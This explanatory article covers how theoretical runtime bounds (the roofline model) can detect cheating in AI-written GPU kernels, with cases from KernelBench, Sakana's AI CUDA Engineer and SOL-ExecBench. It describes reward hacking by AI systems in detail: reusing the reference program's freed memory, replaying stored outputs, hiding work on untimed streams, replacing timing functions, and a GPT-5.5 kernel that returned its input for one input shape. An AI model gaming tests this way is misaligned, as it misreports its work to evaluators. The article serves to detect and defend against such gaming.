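# Using theoretical runtime limits to detect cheating in AI-generated code

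## AI-written GPU code and why its measured speed can be false

A theoretical runtime limit is the shortest time in which given hardware could carry out a given computation. Engineers have long used such limits to judge how much faster a program could become, and more recently to detect cheating by AI systems that write fast code. These systems are scored on measured runtime, and some of their fastest programs are fast because they skip required work. If a measured runtime is below the limit, there is an error in the program, the timing or the calculation of the limit. Most of the evidence about this check comes from kernels written for graphics processors.

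A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, or a few operations joined together. Training or running a neural network means launching kernels one after another, often the same few again and again, so a modest saving in one kernel adds up. A rough estimate in METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) was that well-optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

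Good kernels are hard to write. The programmer has to divide the work among thousands of threads and decide which data to keep in the chip's small, fast memory and which to fetch from its large, slow memory. The programmer must redo much of this for each new generation of hardware. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study from the GPU maker NVIDIA, notes that new generations bring features that matter for performance roughly every year or two, and that many developers may not finish optimising for one generation before the next arrives. The study therefore describes AI assistance as a necessity.

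### How a benchmark scores a kernel

*KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, tests whether language models can write fast GPU code. Each of its 250 tasks supplies a short program in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. This reference program is slow but trusted to give the right answer. The model has to write a replacement that gives the same output in less time. A hundred tasks are single operations, another hundred are short sequences of operations, and fifty are whole networks.

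One of the short sequences gives an example of a real speedup. The reference program multiplies two matrices, divides the result by two, sums along one dimension and scales the sums. When these steps run separately, each one writes its result to the GPU's main memory and the next reads it back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, wrote a single kernel that does all four steps without storing the intermediate results in main memory, and this kernel ran about three times as fast as the reference.

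The benchmark's own code, called the harness, does the scoring. It compiles the generated kernel, fills the inputs with random numbers, runs both programs on them and compares the two outputs number by number. It cannot demand an exact match, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum. So the harness allows a tolerance, a distance by which the kernel's output may differ from the reference output and still count as correct. KernelBench sets both an absolute and a relative tolerance of 0.01. Under PyTorch's usual comparison rule, an output value *y* then passes against a reference value *r* if

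|*y* − *r*| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |*r*|

The lab calls this threshold generous, and it chose the value so that kernels could use less precise arithmetic or a different algorithm. A kernel that passes on five sets of random inputs, all of the same shape, counts as correct. More sets would make a stricter test, but the lab stopped at five to keep the evaluation quick. The harness then times both programs and reports

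speedup = runtime of the reference program ÷ runtime of the generated kernel

A speedup of 2 means the kernel takes half as long as the reference program, and a speedup below 1 means it is slower.

A large speedup can be legitimate. In one KernelBench task, the reference program multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. It builds the full *N* × *N* diagonal matrix, including the zeros off the diagonal, and multiplies it by the *N* × *M* matrix. This takes about 2*N*²*M* operations, nearly all of them on zeros. Scaling each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry gives the same answer with *NM* multiplications. Several models found this shortcut and sped up the task by more than a factor of 12. The speedup depends on how wasteful the reference program is as well as how good the kernel is, so a harness can't just reject every result above a fixed speedup.

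Even code that does not cheat can be hard to time accurately. Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks ran in microseconds on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and the fixed time needed to launch a kernel can far exceed such a short computation. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a 2025 revision, enlarged the inputs so that most of the simpler tasks take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One very simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

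### How a kernel can pass without doing the work

The harness records only the numbers in output memory when the kernel finishes and the measured time, neither of which shows which instructions the GPU executed. Researchers call it benchmark gaming, or reward hacking, when a program scores well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. The term does not necessarily imply intent to deceive, since a language model may produce such a program by accident, and an automatic search will keep it because it scored well.

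The known kinds of gaming differ in where the deception enters:

- A program can skip some or all of the work and return something that the test happens to accept, such as a constant.
- It can replay an output. The program computes the answer once, stores it, and hands back the stored copy when the harness calls it again for timing.
- It can pick up the reference program's answer from memory, as described below.
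- It can do the work where the timer does not look. A GPU takes its instructions from queues called streams, and a timer attached to one stream misses work that the program has placed on another.
- It can tamper with the timer, for instance by replacing the function that reads the clock with one that returns an invented number.

The first three are computation-skipping exploits, in which the program leaves out required work during the timed run and still passes the correctness test. With the last two, the GPU may do all the required work, and only the reported time is false. The Stanford lab also counts it as gaming when a program calls an existing library routine even though the task was to write new code. That breaks the rules of the exercise, but the measured time is real.

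A generated program can pass the correctness check without computing anything by reusing the reference program's memory. The harness first runs the reference program, which writes the correct answer into a block of GPU memory. When the harness no longer needs that block, the memory manager marks it as free without erasing it. The generated program then requests a block of the same size for its output, and the memory manager may give it the one just freed. If the program returns that block unchanged, its output matches the correct answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of AI benchmarks, listed KernelBench's practice of running the reference program before the generated one as a flaw for this reason.

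A program can skip work most easily when the correct answer barely depends on the input. For example, if every correct output value lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a program that fills the output with zeros passes under the tolerance above. Another example is a task that applies softmax, which turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that add up to 1, and then takes their mean. The mean is always 1/*n*, so a program can output that constant without reading the input. When METR adapted KernelBench for its own study, it removed 45 of the 250 tasks for faults such as these. In some of the removed tasks, outputs varied so little between random inputs that a stored output would have passed.

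Random testing can also pass faulty kernels when no gaming is involved. In one example from the 2025 audit, KernelBench graded a kernel correct even though its threads read each other's results without the necessary safeguard. According to the audit, the random inputs also never vary in shape or memory layout. "Correct" here means that a kernel agreed with the reference program on a handful of similar inputs, on one machine.

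These problems matter more because AI systems make many attempts at each task. METR's agent made 300 attempts at each problem with most models, and METR kept the fastest that passed. If one attempt happens to exploit a flaw in the test harness, it will probably be the fastest and become the reported result.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of such a failure is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese start-up Sakana AI presented on 20 February 2025. The system translates PyTorch programs into kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform, and then speeds them up. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described an evolutionary search in which several language models propose variants of a working kernel. The harness checks each variant against the PyTorch reference and times it. The models then receive up to five of the correct kernels, sorted from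 slowest to fastest, before they write the next batch.

The company advertised kernels 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. On the project's page, Lange and colleagues reported speedups of up to 381x for one normalisation operation and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices. The median speedup over all 250 KernelBench tasks was much lower, at 1.34x.

Outsiders began re-running the published kernels almost immediately. AINews' *AI Engineer Summit Day 1* (2025), a digest of online discussion among AI engineers, reports that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was actually three times slower than the baseline, so its reported runtime was wrong by a factor of about 450. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer gave the code to o3-mini, an OpenAI model of the time, which found the bug in 11 seconds. Beyer concluded that straightforward CUDA code is unlikely to beat kernels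 that experts have already optimised, and that inconsistent benchmark results are a sign that something is wrong. The digest also reports that other engineers found kernels in the collection that did effectively nothing, and others that reused memory.

Tri Dao, a computer scientist known for the widely used fast kernel FlashAttention, reportedly raised a different objection, that Sakana's results were about 30 times above the hardware's theoretical maximum. If the report is accurate, someone with the GPU's specification sheet could have rejected those results without reading the code.

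By 24 February, Sakana AI had conceded the point. According to its statement, quoted almost in full in Halfacree (2025), *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and it could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had made the harness more robust, and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary corrected gains were closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. Those gains correspond to speedups of 1.1 to 2, a range that includes the original median. The most damaging errors seem to have been among the extreme results, which were also the ones that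 made the headlines.

Before the launch, Sakana had already caught its system cheating by reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run, and had thrown those results out. METR had also publicly reported a similar problem six days before the announcement. It had removed a result that was "way too fast", probably because the program had been given memory that still held the reference program's answer. Someone at METR caught this by noticing the absurd speed and then reading the code.

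The company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), revisited 200 KernelBench tasks. Much of the apparent speedup again came from loopholes in the benchmark, with false speedups of 50 to 120 times in some cases. The paper introduces a stricter harness, robust-kbench, which tests kernels under more varied conditions.

### Why a list of known cheats is not enough

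Each kind of gaming can be countered once someone has seen it. The harness can overwrite the reference program's memory before the generated kernel runs, change the inputs between calls, wait for every stream to finish before stopping the timer, and block the generated code from accessing its timing functions. A reviewer, human or AI, can search the code for familiar tricks. Benchmarks should take these precautions, but each one addresses a mechanism that is already understood, and the list of exploits keeps growing. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collected 15 exploit strategies against KernelBench from public reports alone.

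The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, wrote that even after it patches known exploits, "new ones emerge, often even harder to detect". It recommends that researchers carefully inspect any high-scoring output, regardless of what the automatic checks find. This is practical for a few dozen kernels, but Sakana's release contained more than 17,000 that the company had described as verified. A system that learns from its scores during training also needs each program judged long before a person could read it.

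The errors also distort results that look reasonable. Hari and colleagues found that without filtering for gaming, the speedups in their own experiments would have been up to 1.9 times too high, an error too small to seem absurd at first sight.

METR's reviewer and Dao could tell from experience that a program's runtime was too short for the job, without needing to know how the program had cheated. The same revision of KernelBench generalized this into a guideline for ruling out physically impossible claims, and in March 2026 Hari and colleagues built and tested a system that applies it automatically. For each task, they calculate the shortest time in which the GPU could do the required work, which engineers call the speed-of-light bound, and flag kernels that report a shorter time. The calculation uses only the task and the hardware's specifications, so it can also catch cheats that nobody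 has seen before, provided that they push the reported time below the bound.

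## How the shortest possible runtime is calculated

To run a kernel, a GPU has to carry out arithmetic and move data between its main memory and the chip. The manufacturer publishes a maximum speed for both, which gives two minimum times:

compute time = FLOPs ÷ peak FLOP rate

memory time = bytes moved ÷ peak memory bandwidth

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Bandwidth is the number of bytes that can pass between main memory and the chip in a second. The bound is the larger of the two times:

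bound = max(compute time, memory time)

The shortest possible runtime is the larger of the arithmetic time and the data transfer time, not their sum, because a GPU can fetch the data for one part of a job while it does arithmetic on another. If the arithmetic takes at least 3 milliseconds and the transfer at least 2, a kernel that overlaps them perfectly finishes in 3. A limit of 5 milliseconds would be too high, since a kernel that overlaps the two well can run faster than that. Using the larger time instead of the sum lowers the limit by at most half.

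### The roofline model

The formula is a rearranged version of the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline* (2009), proposed as a simple guide for programmers. Their readers wanted to know how much faster a program could become, so the model gives a maximum speed instead of a minimum time:

attainable FLOP rate = min(peak FLOP rate, peak bandwidth × intensity)

Intensity here is the number of FLOPs a kernel performs per byte it moves to or from main memory. Williams and colleagues named it operational intensity because "arithmetic intensity" then referred to traffic between the processor and its cache, the small, fast memory on the chip. NVIDIA's researchers now use "arithmetic intensity" for the main-memory ratio. Dividing a kernel's FLOPs by the attainable rate gives the bound above, since FLOPs ÷ (bandwidth × intensity) equals bytes ÷ bandwidth.

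The two limits are equal at one particular intensity, the ridge point:

ridge point = peak FLOP rate ÷ peak bandwidth

A kernel whose intensity is above the ridge point is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic sets its minimum time. A kernel with a lower intensity is memory-bound. The ridge point is a property of the hardware, so an engineer can calculate it once per chip and then classify any kernel by its intensity.

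Ridge points have risen because arithmetic has sped up more than memory. Williams and colleagues compared two generations of an AMD server processor, the Opteron X2 and X4. The X4 had the same memory bandwidth as the X2 but slightly more than four times the peak FLOP rate, which raised the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOPs per byte. The ridge point for an H100 in the example below is about 112, although that figure is for less precise arithmetic. Adding two arrays of 4-byte numbers takes one FLOP for every 12 bytes moved, an intensity of about 0.08 FLOPs per byte. On such a GPU, the arithmetic in that kernel takes far less time than moving the data, so the bound is the time needed to move the data.

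### A worked example

Hari and colleagues give a sample calculation for their version of the first KernelBench task, which multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an H100.

They start with the arithmetic. Each number in the output is the product of a row and a column, which takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,095 additions, or roughly 2*N* operations with *N* = 4096. There are *N*² outputs, so

FLOPs = 2*N*³ = 2 × 4096³ ≈ 1.374 × 10¹¹

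This operation count is for the standard method of multiplying matrices. Some algorithms need fewer operations, so a program that uses one could, without cheating, run faster than a bound calculated from this count.

Next comes the data. The kernel has to read two matrices and write one. Each has about 16.8 million numbers, and each number takes up 4 bytes:

bytes = 3 × 4096² × 4 ≈ 2.013 × 10⁸

The hardware figures need more care. An H100 multiplies matrices in its tensor cores, units built for that purpose, whose speed depends on the number format. Hari and colleagues assume TF32 here, a format in which the tensor cores round 32-bit inputs before multiplying them. (Formats with fewer bits are faster and give a lower bound.) The published TF32 peak is 494.7 trillion FLOPs per second at the chip's maximum clock speed of 1980 MHz. For repeatable timings, the researchers had locked the clock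 at 1500 MHz, and the arithmetic rate falls in proportion:

494.7 × 1500 ÷ 1980 ≈ 374.8 trillion FLOPs per second

The memory has its own clock, which ran at full speed, so the bandwidth stays at the published 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The two times are then

compute time = 1.374 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3.748 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 0.367 ms

memory time = 2.013 × 10⁸ ÷ 3.35 × 10¹² ≈ 0.060 ms

and the bound is 0.367 milliseconds. The intensities agree with this. The task has 682.6 FLOPs per byte against a ridge point of 111.9, so it is compute-bound by a factor of about six, the same factor that separates the two times.

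The hardware figures are easy to get wrong. Without the clock correction, the bound would be 0.278 ms instead of 0.367 ms, and the check would miss any false runtime between the two. Assuming too low a clock speed is worse, because the check could then flag code that didn't cheat. If the bound assumed 1500 MHz but the GPU ran at 1980 MHz, a legitimate kernel that reached 90% of the peak rate would finish in about 0.31 ms, below the supposed minimum. NVIDIA also advertises a TF32 rate of 989 trillion FLOPs per second, but that rate applies only to matrices with a particular pattern of zeros. Using it for ordinary matrices would halve the bound.

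### Why the assumptions favour the kernel

A check for cheating needs a runtime bound that no legitimate kernel can beat. A bound that is too low misses some cheating programs, but one that is too high flags legitimate ones. When the time a job needs is uncertain, it is therefore safer to use the assumption that gives a shorter runtime.

Most importantly, Hari and colleagues assume that a kernel reads each input number from main memory once and writes each output number once. A real kernel can come close to this only if the cache holds every number until the kernel has finished with it. In the matrix example, each input number contributes to 4,096 outputs. Without a cache, the kernel would have to fetch a full row and column for every output, about 5.5 × 10¹¹ bytes in total, and the memory time would be 164 ms instead of 0.060 ms.

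Real kernels fall between these extremes because they compute the output in blocks and reuse the inputs within each block. With blocks of 1024 × 1024 numbers, the kernel reads each input matrix four times. This raises the memory time to 0.18 ms, which is still less than the compute time, so the bound remains 0.367 ms. With blocks of 256 × 256, it reads each input matrix sixteen times, which takes 0.66 ms if every read goes to main memory. The 0.367 ms bound would then be lower than necessary for any kernel restricted to such blocks. Assuming perfect caching therefore often doesn't change the bound for a compute-bound task, but if a memory-bound task requires any repeated reading, the real minimum is higher than the calculated one.

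Perfect overlap is another favourable assumption, which lowers the bound in the example from 0.427 ms, the sum of the two times, to 0.367 ms. The calculation also assumes that every arithmetic unit runs at its peak rate throughout. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which recommends doing the same check by hand, notes that it ignores kernel launch time and all data movement within the chip. The lab calls the result very conservative and expects most well-optimised kernels to take longer. It suggests a closer look even at a kernel that exactly reaches the limit.

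The right hardware figures depend on what the bound is for. Williams and colleagues measured the memory bandwidth that programs could sustain in practice, which was often well below the published peak. On the Opteron X4, a standard memory benchmark reached 16.6 of a nominal 21.2 billion bytes per second. The measured figure is more useful to a programmer looking for room to improve. For detecting cheats, the published peak is safer because someone may later write a kernel that uses the memory better than the benchmark did.

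Hari and colleagues calculate the bound once for each task, before any agent starts work, and compare every later attempt with the same number.

### Fused and unfused bounds

Most tasks consist of several operations, and there is more than one way to count the data that passes between them. Separate kernels pass this data through main memory, while a fused kernel, which combines several operations, keeps it on the chip. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA tool that calculates three versions of the bound from a program's source code. All three use the same number of FLOPs and differ only in how they count memory traffic.

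- The **unfused** bound treats each operation separately, with its inputs coming from main memory and its output going back there. The tool calculates a bound for each operation and adds them up.
- The **fused** bound leaves out the traffic for intermediate results wherever neighbouring operations could share the chip's fast memory. It assumes unlimited cache.
- The **cache-aware** bound also allows fusion, but takes the limited size of the on-chip memory into account. The tool searches for the division into blocks that moves the fewest bytes, and counts the repeated reads that remain.

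A small example from Huang and colleagues shows why the unfused bound is unsafe for detecting cheats. The program multiplies a batch of inputs by one matrix, adds a constant to each column, and multiplies the result by another matrix. This takes 83.9 million FLOPs. If the two steps run separately, they move 2.03 million bytes, so memory is the bottleneck and the bound is 1.00 microseconds. About half of those bytes come from writing the intermediate result to main memory and reading it back. A fused kernel avoids this and moves only 0.99 million bytes, which takes about half a microsecond. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, and the bound drops to 0.82 microseconds.

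Hari and colleagues flag a program if its runtime is more than 10% below the bound. The unfused bound gives a threshold of 0.90 microseconds, so the check would flag an honest fused kernel that runs in 0.85 microseconds, even though a good programmer would fuse the operations. The fused bound gives a threshold of about 0.74 microseconds, so the same kernel passes.

The unfused bound can also be higher because it takes the larger of arithmetic time and transfer time for each operation before adding them up. Suppose one operation needs 3 ms of arithmetic and 1 ms of data transfer, and another needs 1 ms of arithmetic and 3 ms of transfer. Each has a bound of 3 ms, so the unfused bound is 6 ms. A kernel that does both together needs 4 ms of arithmetic and 4 ms of transfer. If these overlap perfectly, it can finish in 4 ms, even if it transfers just as much data.

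The gap can be wide on larger programs. Huang and colleagues compared the bounds with the runtime of ordinary PyTorch code on an H100. The table gives the geometric mean ratio of PyTorch's runtime to each bound, so a larger number means a lower bound.

| Bound | Single operations | Short sequences of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfused | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Fused | 4.3 | 21.6 |
| Cache-aware | 1.9 | 10.5 |

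For short sequences, the unfused bound is typically about four times as high as the fused one. Huang and colleagues put the ratio at 7.8 for the whole networks in KernelBench. Fusion is much of what these benchmarks are meant to reward, and if an AI system got good at it, many of its best honest kernels could run faster than the unfused bound allows.

The choice between the fused and the cache-aware bound is less clear. In principle, no kernel can run faster than either one, and the cache-aware bound is about twice as high, so it would catch false runtimes that the fused bound misses. But it depends on a correct model of the chip's on-chip memory and of every way a kernel might divide up the work. If the model leaves out a better division, the bound is too high and honest kernels get flagged. Hari and colleagues assumed perfect fusion and perfect caching for their check, which seems right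 while a false accusation does serious harm. Even the fused bound can be too high, since a tool that misses a possible fusion will count memory traffic that a better kernel avoids.

### Calculating bounds for hundreds of tasks

An engineer can work out the bound for a matrix product in a few minutes, but doing so for a whole network requires tracking the size of every intermediate result through dozens of layers. Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks require a program to calculate the bounds.

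Existing tools for counting FLOPs solve only part of the problem. Huang and colleagues tried two of them, fvcore and ptflops, on 270 KernelBench tasks (the usual 250 and a fourth level of 20 larger models). fvcore gave usable counts for 75% of the tasks and ptflops for 84%. Both returned zero for many simple operations, and neither reports memory traffic, which is needed to calculate memory time. Profilers don't help either, because they measure how busy each part of the GPU was while one particular kernel ran.

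Another option is to ask a language model for the shortest possible runtime. For their sample report, Hari and colleagues told a model to count the work, look up the hardware limits, calculate the two times, and identify the bottleneck. For a single matrix product, the result is easy to check by hand. Huang and colleagues tested how far this approach can go by asking Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, to estimate bounds directly.

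| KernelBench level | Tasks | Correct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 100 | 96% |
| 2: short sequences | 100 | 100% |
| 3: whole networks | 50 | 38% |
| 4: larger models | 20 | 45% |
| All | 270 | 83% |

On Level 3, the usual failure was getting dimensions wrong. Many layers in an image-processing network change the height and width of the data, and one wrong size carries through to everything after it. Of the 46 wrong estimates, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten. A bound ten times too high would flag every kernel that came within a factor of nine of the true limit, including most of the good ones, while a bound ten times too low would let through a program that skipped most of its work. Newer models would probably do better, but an overall accuracy of 83% is misleading in any case, because the errors are concentrated in the complicated tasks where people are least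 able to spot them.

SOLAR still uses a language model, but only for a job whose result a computer can check. It works in three stages.

1. A language model translates the source program into a simple form made of loops. The loops in each kernel have fixed lengths, and no step may depend on the values of the data. This translation is itself a working program. The tool runs it, compares its output with that of the original, and returns any mismatch to the model for another attempt.
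2. An ordinary program with no language model in it converts the loops into a standard notation for operations on arrays. A matrix product becomes MK, KN → MN, where each letter stands for a dimension. The number of multiply-and-add steps is the product of all the dimensions, *M* × *K* × *N*, and the traffic is the combined size of the three matrices, *MK* + *KN* + *MN*. With every dimension at 4096 and two FLOPs per step, these are the same counts as in the worked example.
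3. The tool applies the roofline formula with the figures for the chosen hardware, and reports the unfused, fused and cache-aware bounds.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier version of the tool to calculate bounds for a benchmark of 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models, with about 16 input sizes for most problems. That version kept a table of known PyTorch operations and how to convert them. If an operation wasn't in the table, a language model wrote a conversion, and the tool tested it against the original before adding it. In one of the paper's examples, a matrix product followed by an addition, the tool counted 126 million bytes of fused traffic, calculated an intensity of 427, and arrived at a bound of 0.06 ms on a B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU.

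Huang and colleagues report that SOLAR could analyse all 270 KernelBench tasks and that no measured runtime fell below its bound. This is encouraging, but the check could miss bounds that are far too high. On Level 3, PyTorch typically takes 54.6 times as long as the fused bound. If an error made the bound for such a task ten times higher, PyTorch would still take about five times as long as the bound, and the error would go unnoticed. Single operations are a harder test because PyTorch typically takes only 4.3 times as long as the bound. The best evidence would come from kernels that experts have pushed close to the hardware's limit, but few of these exist for whole networks.

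Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong translation can pass the translation check if the test inputs happen not to reveal the difference. A faulty kernel can pass KernelBench's correctness test in a similar way. Matching outputs also don't prove that the translation does the least possible work. If the reference program performs a wasteful calculation, a faithful translation performs it too, and the bound will include work that a kernel could legitimately avoid. The tool uses the shapes of the arrays but not their contents, so it can't account for shortcuts that the data would allow.

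### Which code has a usable bound

The formula isn't specific to NVIDIA's chips. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to Huawei's Ascend 910B2, a neural processing unit (NPU), or chip designed for running neural networks. The benchmark has 53 operations and 1,060 test cases, each with its own minimum time.

The Ascend chip needs a more detailed calculation because the programmer has to manage several kinds of data movement separately. Gao and colleagues divide the chip into six units that can all work at once. One multiplies matrices, one handles other arithmetic, and four move data between the different memories. For a given way of organising the work, such as a particular block size, they estimate how long each unit would be busy. The slowest unit sets the minimum time, and they then look for the organisation of the work that makes this time as short as possible:

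bound = min over ways of organising the work (max over the six units of the unit's working time)

The roofline formula is the same calculation with two units and no choice about how to organise the work. Gao and colleagues consider only arrangements that fit in on-chip memory, so their bound resembles SOLAR's cache-aware bound. Data movement was the bottleneck in 63% of their cases and matrix multiplication in 11%. An error in counting bytes would therefore matter more in this benchmark than an error in counting FLOPs.

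Ordinary processors (CPUs) have bounds too, which are easiest to calculate for simple programs limited by memory traffic. One example from Williams and colleagues is multiplying a sparse matrix, one made up mostly of zeros, by a list of numbers. Programs store only the nonzero entries, typically using 8 bytes for each value and 4 for its position, and do one multiplication and one addition per entry. That is 2 FLOPs for 12 bytes, or 0.17 FLOPs per byte. Storing the entries in small blocks eliminates most of the position data and raises the intensity to as much as 0.25. Both figures are below the ridge points of all four computers they studied.

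For a matrix with 100 million nonzero entries, the values alone take up 0.8 billion bytes. The Opteron X4, with its nominal bandwidth of 21.2 billion bytes per second, needs at least 38 ms to read them, while the arithmetic would take less than 3 ms. So if a program's reported runtime on that machine is 10 ms, it can't have read the whole matrix from memory. The same kind of calculation works for another program Williams and colleagues studied, which repeatedly updates each point of a three-dimensional grid from its neighbours and has an intensity of 0.33 to 0.50.

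In all these cases, the necessary work can be calculated before the program runs. The sizes of the inputs determine how many numbers the program must read and, for a given method, how many operations it must perform. SOLAR requires loops to have fixed lengths and no branches that depend on the data, and these restrictions describe fairly well where such calculations are possible.

For much other software, such as a compiler, a route planner or a program that searches for the best timetable, the amount of work depends on the particular input and on how good the method is, and nobody knows the minimum. Any program that has to read all of its input still has a memory time, which may be useful for a program that scans a huge file. But a timetabling problem might fit into 10,000 bytes, which even the Opteron could read in half a microsecond, while a real search takes minutes. A program that skipped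 the search and returned a stored answer would almost certainly take longer than half a microsecond, so the check would never flag it.

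## What a runtime below the bound shows

Hari and colleagues flag a program if

measured runtime < 0.9 × bound

The check therefore flags a reported time only if it is more than 10% below the shortest time the GPU should need. For the matrix product in the worked example, the check uses a bound of 0.183 ms, half the earlier figure, because it assumes faster arithmetic in the 16-bit number format FP16. It would flag any runtime under 0.165 ms but let 0.175 ms pass, although no FP16 kernel should run that fast either.

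### Why there is a margin

Hari and colleagues allow the 10% as a buffer for measurement noise in kernels that run close to the bound. A kernel that takes twice as long as the bound doesn't need the buffer, because ordinary timing errors don't halve a runtime. But if a kernel runs exactly at the bound and the errors fall evenly on both sides, about half of its measurements will be below the bound.

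Searching for the fastest kernel makes this worse. The agents in the study had 40 attempts at each problem, and the fastest correct attempt counted. If all 40 kernels ran exactly at the bound and their measured times had a standard deviation of 2%, the fastest would appear to be about 4% below the bound on average, without any cheating.

The researchers reduced timing noise by locking the GPU's clock and by timing with Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA profiler that records the time a kernel spends on the GPU and excludes launch delays. Even so, a percentage margin protects long kernels better than short ones, because an error of half a microsecond is 10% of a 5-microsecond runtime but less than 0.01% of a 7-millisecond one.

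When the Stanford lab recommended a closer look at any kernel that exactly reached the limit, such a result was more likely to be a mistake than an achievement. AI-written kernels have since come much closer to the limit. In Hari and colleagues' study, the best kernels for some problems came within 25% of the bound. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, an article by Lin, Modi and colleagues from NVIDIA and the software company Cursor, reports a kernel that closed about 97% of the gap between an optimised PyTorch program and the bound. The kernel computes attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) describes another attention kernel, which the company's WarpSpeed system wrote for the 4-bit number format NVFP4. According to the company, it runs "essentially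 at the speed of light" and 14.9 times faster than the optimised reference.

Both are companies' claims about their own systems, and doubleAI attributes Cursor's largest leads over WarpSpeed to reward hacking. Results this close to the bound still deserve scrutiny. But if even some of them are legitimate, a check without a margin would flag good work because of timing errors.

### Three premises

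A program can't report a runtime below the bound if three premises are true:

1. The program did the required work, which takes at least the FLOPs and bytes counted in the bound.
2. The GPU can't do that much work in less time than the bound.
3. The reported runtime is the time the GPU actually took.

If a runtime is below the bound by more than noise can explain, at least one premise is false, but the runtime alone doesn't show which one. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's guideline likewise says only that "something is wrong" if a kernel is faster than the limit.

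A measured runtime can fall below the bound because the program skipped work, which is what the check is meant to find. The bound may also be too high because it counts work that an honest program can avoid, for example with less precise arithmetic or a better algorithm, or because whoever calculated it assumed too low a clock speed or looked up the wrong peak rate. Finally, the measurement may be wrong because the timer missed part of the work or the program altered the timer.

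None of the premises mentions a method of cheating, which is why the check can catch methods that nobody has listed.

Lin and colleagues, who built SOL-ExecBench, found an exploit that would have been hard to predict. One submission created a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay with little overhead, but its main kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded. The kernel therefore ran once, during the recording, and left the correct answer in the output memory. The replays that the harness timed contained no work and finished almost immediately. A reviewer would need to know how two software libraries handle streams to find this in the code, but needs only the reported runtime to find it with the bound.

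Other submissions contained precompiled machine code, stored as a text string and loaded when the program ran. A reviewer can't tell what such code does by reading the source, but can still compare its runtime with the bound.

Altered timers make the third premise false instead of the first. In Lin and colleagues' tests, 134 submissions (3.3% of the total) replaced functions that the harness relied on for timing, such as the one that returns the elapsed time. Another 100 ran work on streams that the timer didn't measure. The benchmark caught these with purpose-built runtime checks and a language model that reviewed the code. The bound would have caught many of them without either, because it flags any reported time that is too short, whether the GPU did too little work or the program falsified the time. It won't flag a false time that is at or above the bound.

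A harness can also protect the third premise directly. SOL-ExecBench compares the memory addresses of the critical timing functions before and after each run to check whether the program has replaced them. According to doubleAI, the benchmark has also switched to a timing method that records kernels on every stream. When the timing is hard to manipulate, a runtime below the bound more likely means that the program skipped work or the bound is wrong.

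### A ReLU program that returned its input

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on KernelBench and found a program whose reported runtime was far below the bound. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote it for the ReLU task, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The benchmark filled the 4,096 × 393,216 input matrix with random numbers between 0 and 1, so it had no negative numbers to replace.

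GPT-5.5's program checked whether its input had exactly these dimensions and, if so, returned the input unchanged. It passed the correctness test with a speedup of 374, the highest Zhang and colleagues observed in the benchmark.

The bound is easy to calculate. A ReLU kernel has to read every number once and write every number once, at 4 bytes each:

bytes = 2 × 4 × 4096 × 393,216 ≈ 1.288 × 10¹⁰

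An H100 has a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs at least 3.85 ms to move this much data. The arithmetic is only one comparison per number and takes far less time, so the memory time sets the bound. Zhang and colleagues used an H200, whose bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second lowers the bound to 2.68 ms. The check would then flag any runtime under 2.42 ms.

The program's runtime follows from its speedup and the runtime of the reference program. On an H100, the Stanford lab measured 6.97 ms for PyTorch's ReLU in the enlarged version of the task, which is 1.8 times the bound. If PyTorch also takes 1.8 times the bound on an H200, its runtime there is about 4.9 ms. GPT-5.5's program would then have taken

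4.9 ÷ 374 ≈ 0.013 ms

or about one two-hundredth of the bound. This estimate could be far off without changing the outcome. To avoid the flag, the program would have needed at least 2.42 ms, and the reference program 374 times as long, or about 0.9 seconds. That is 130 times what PyTorch needed on the H100.

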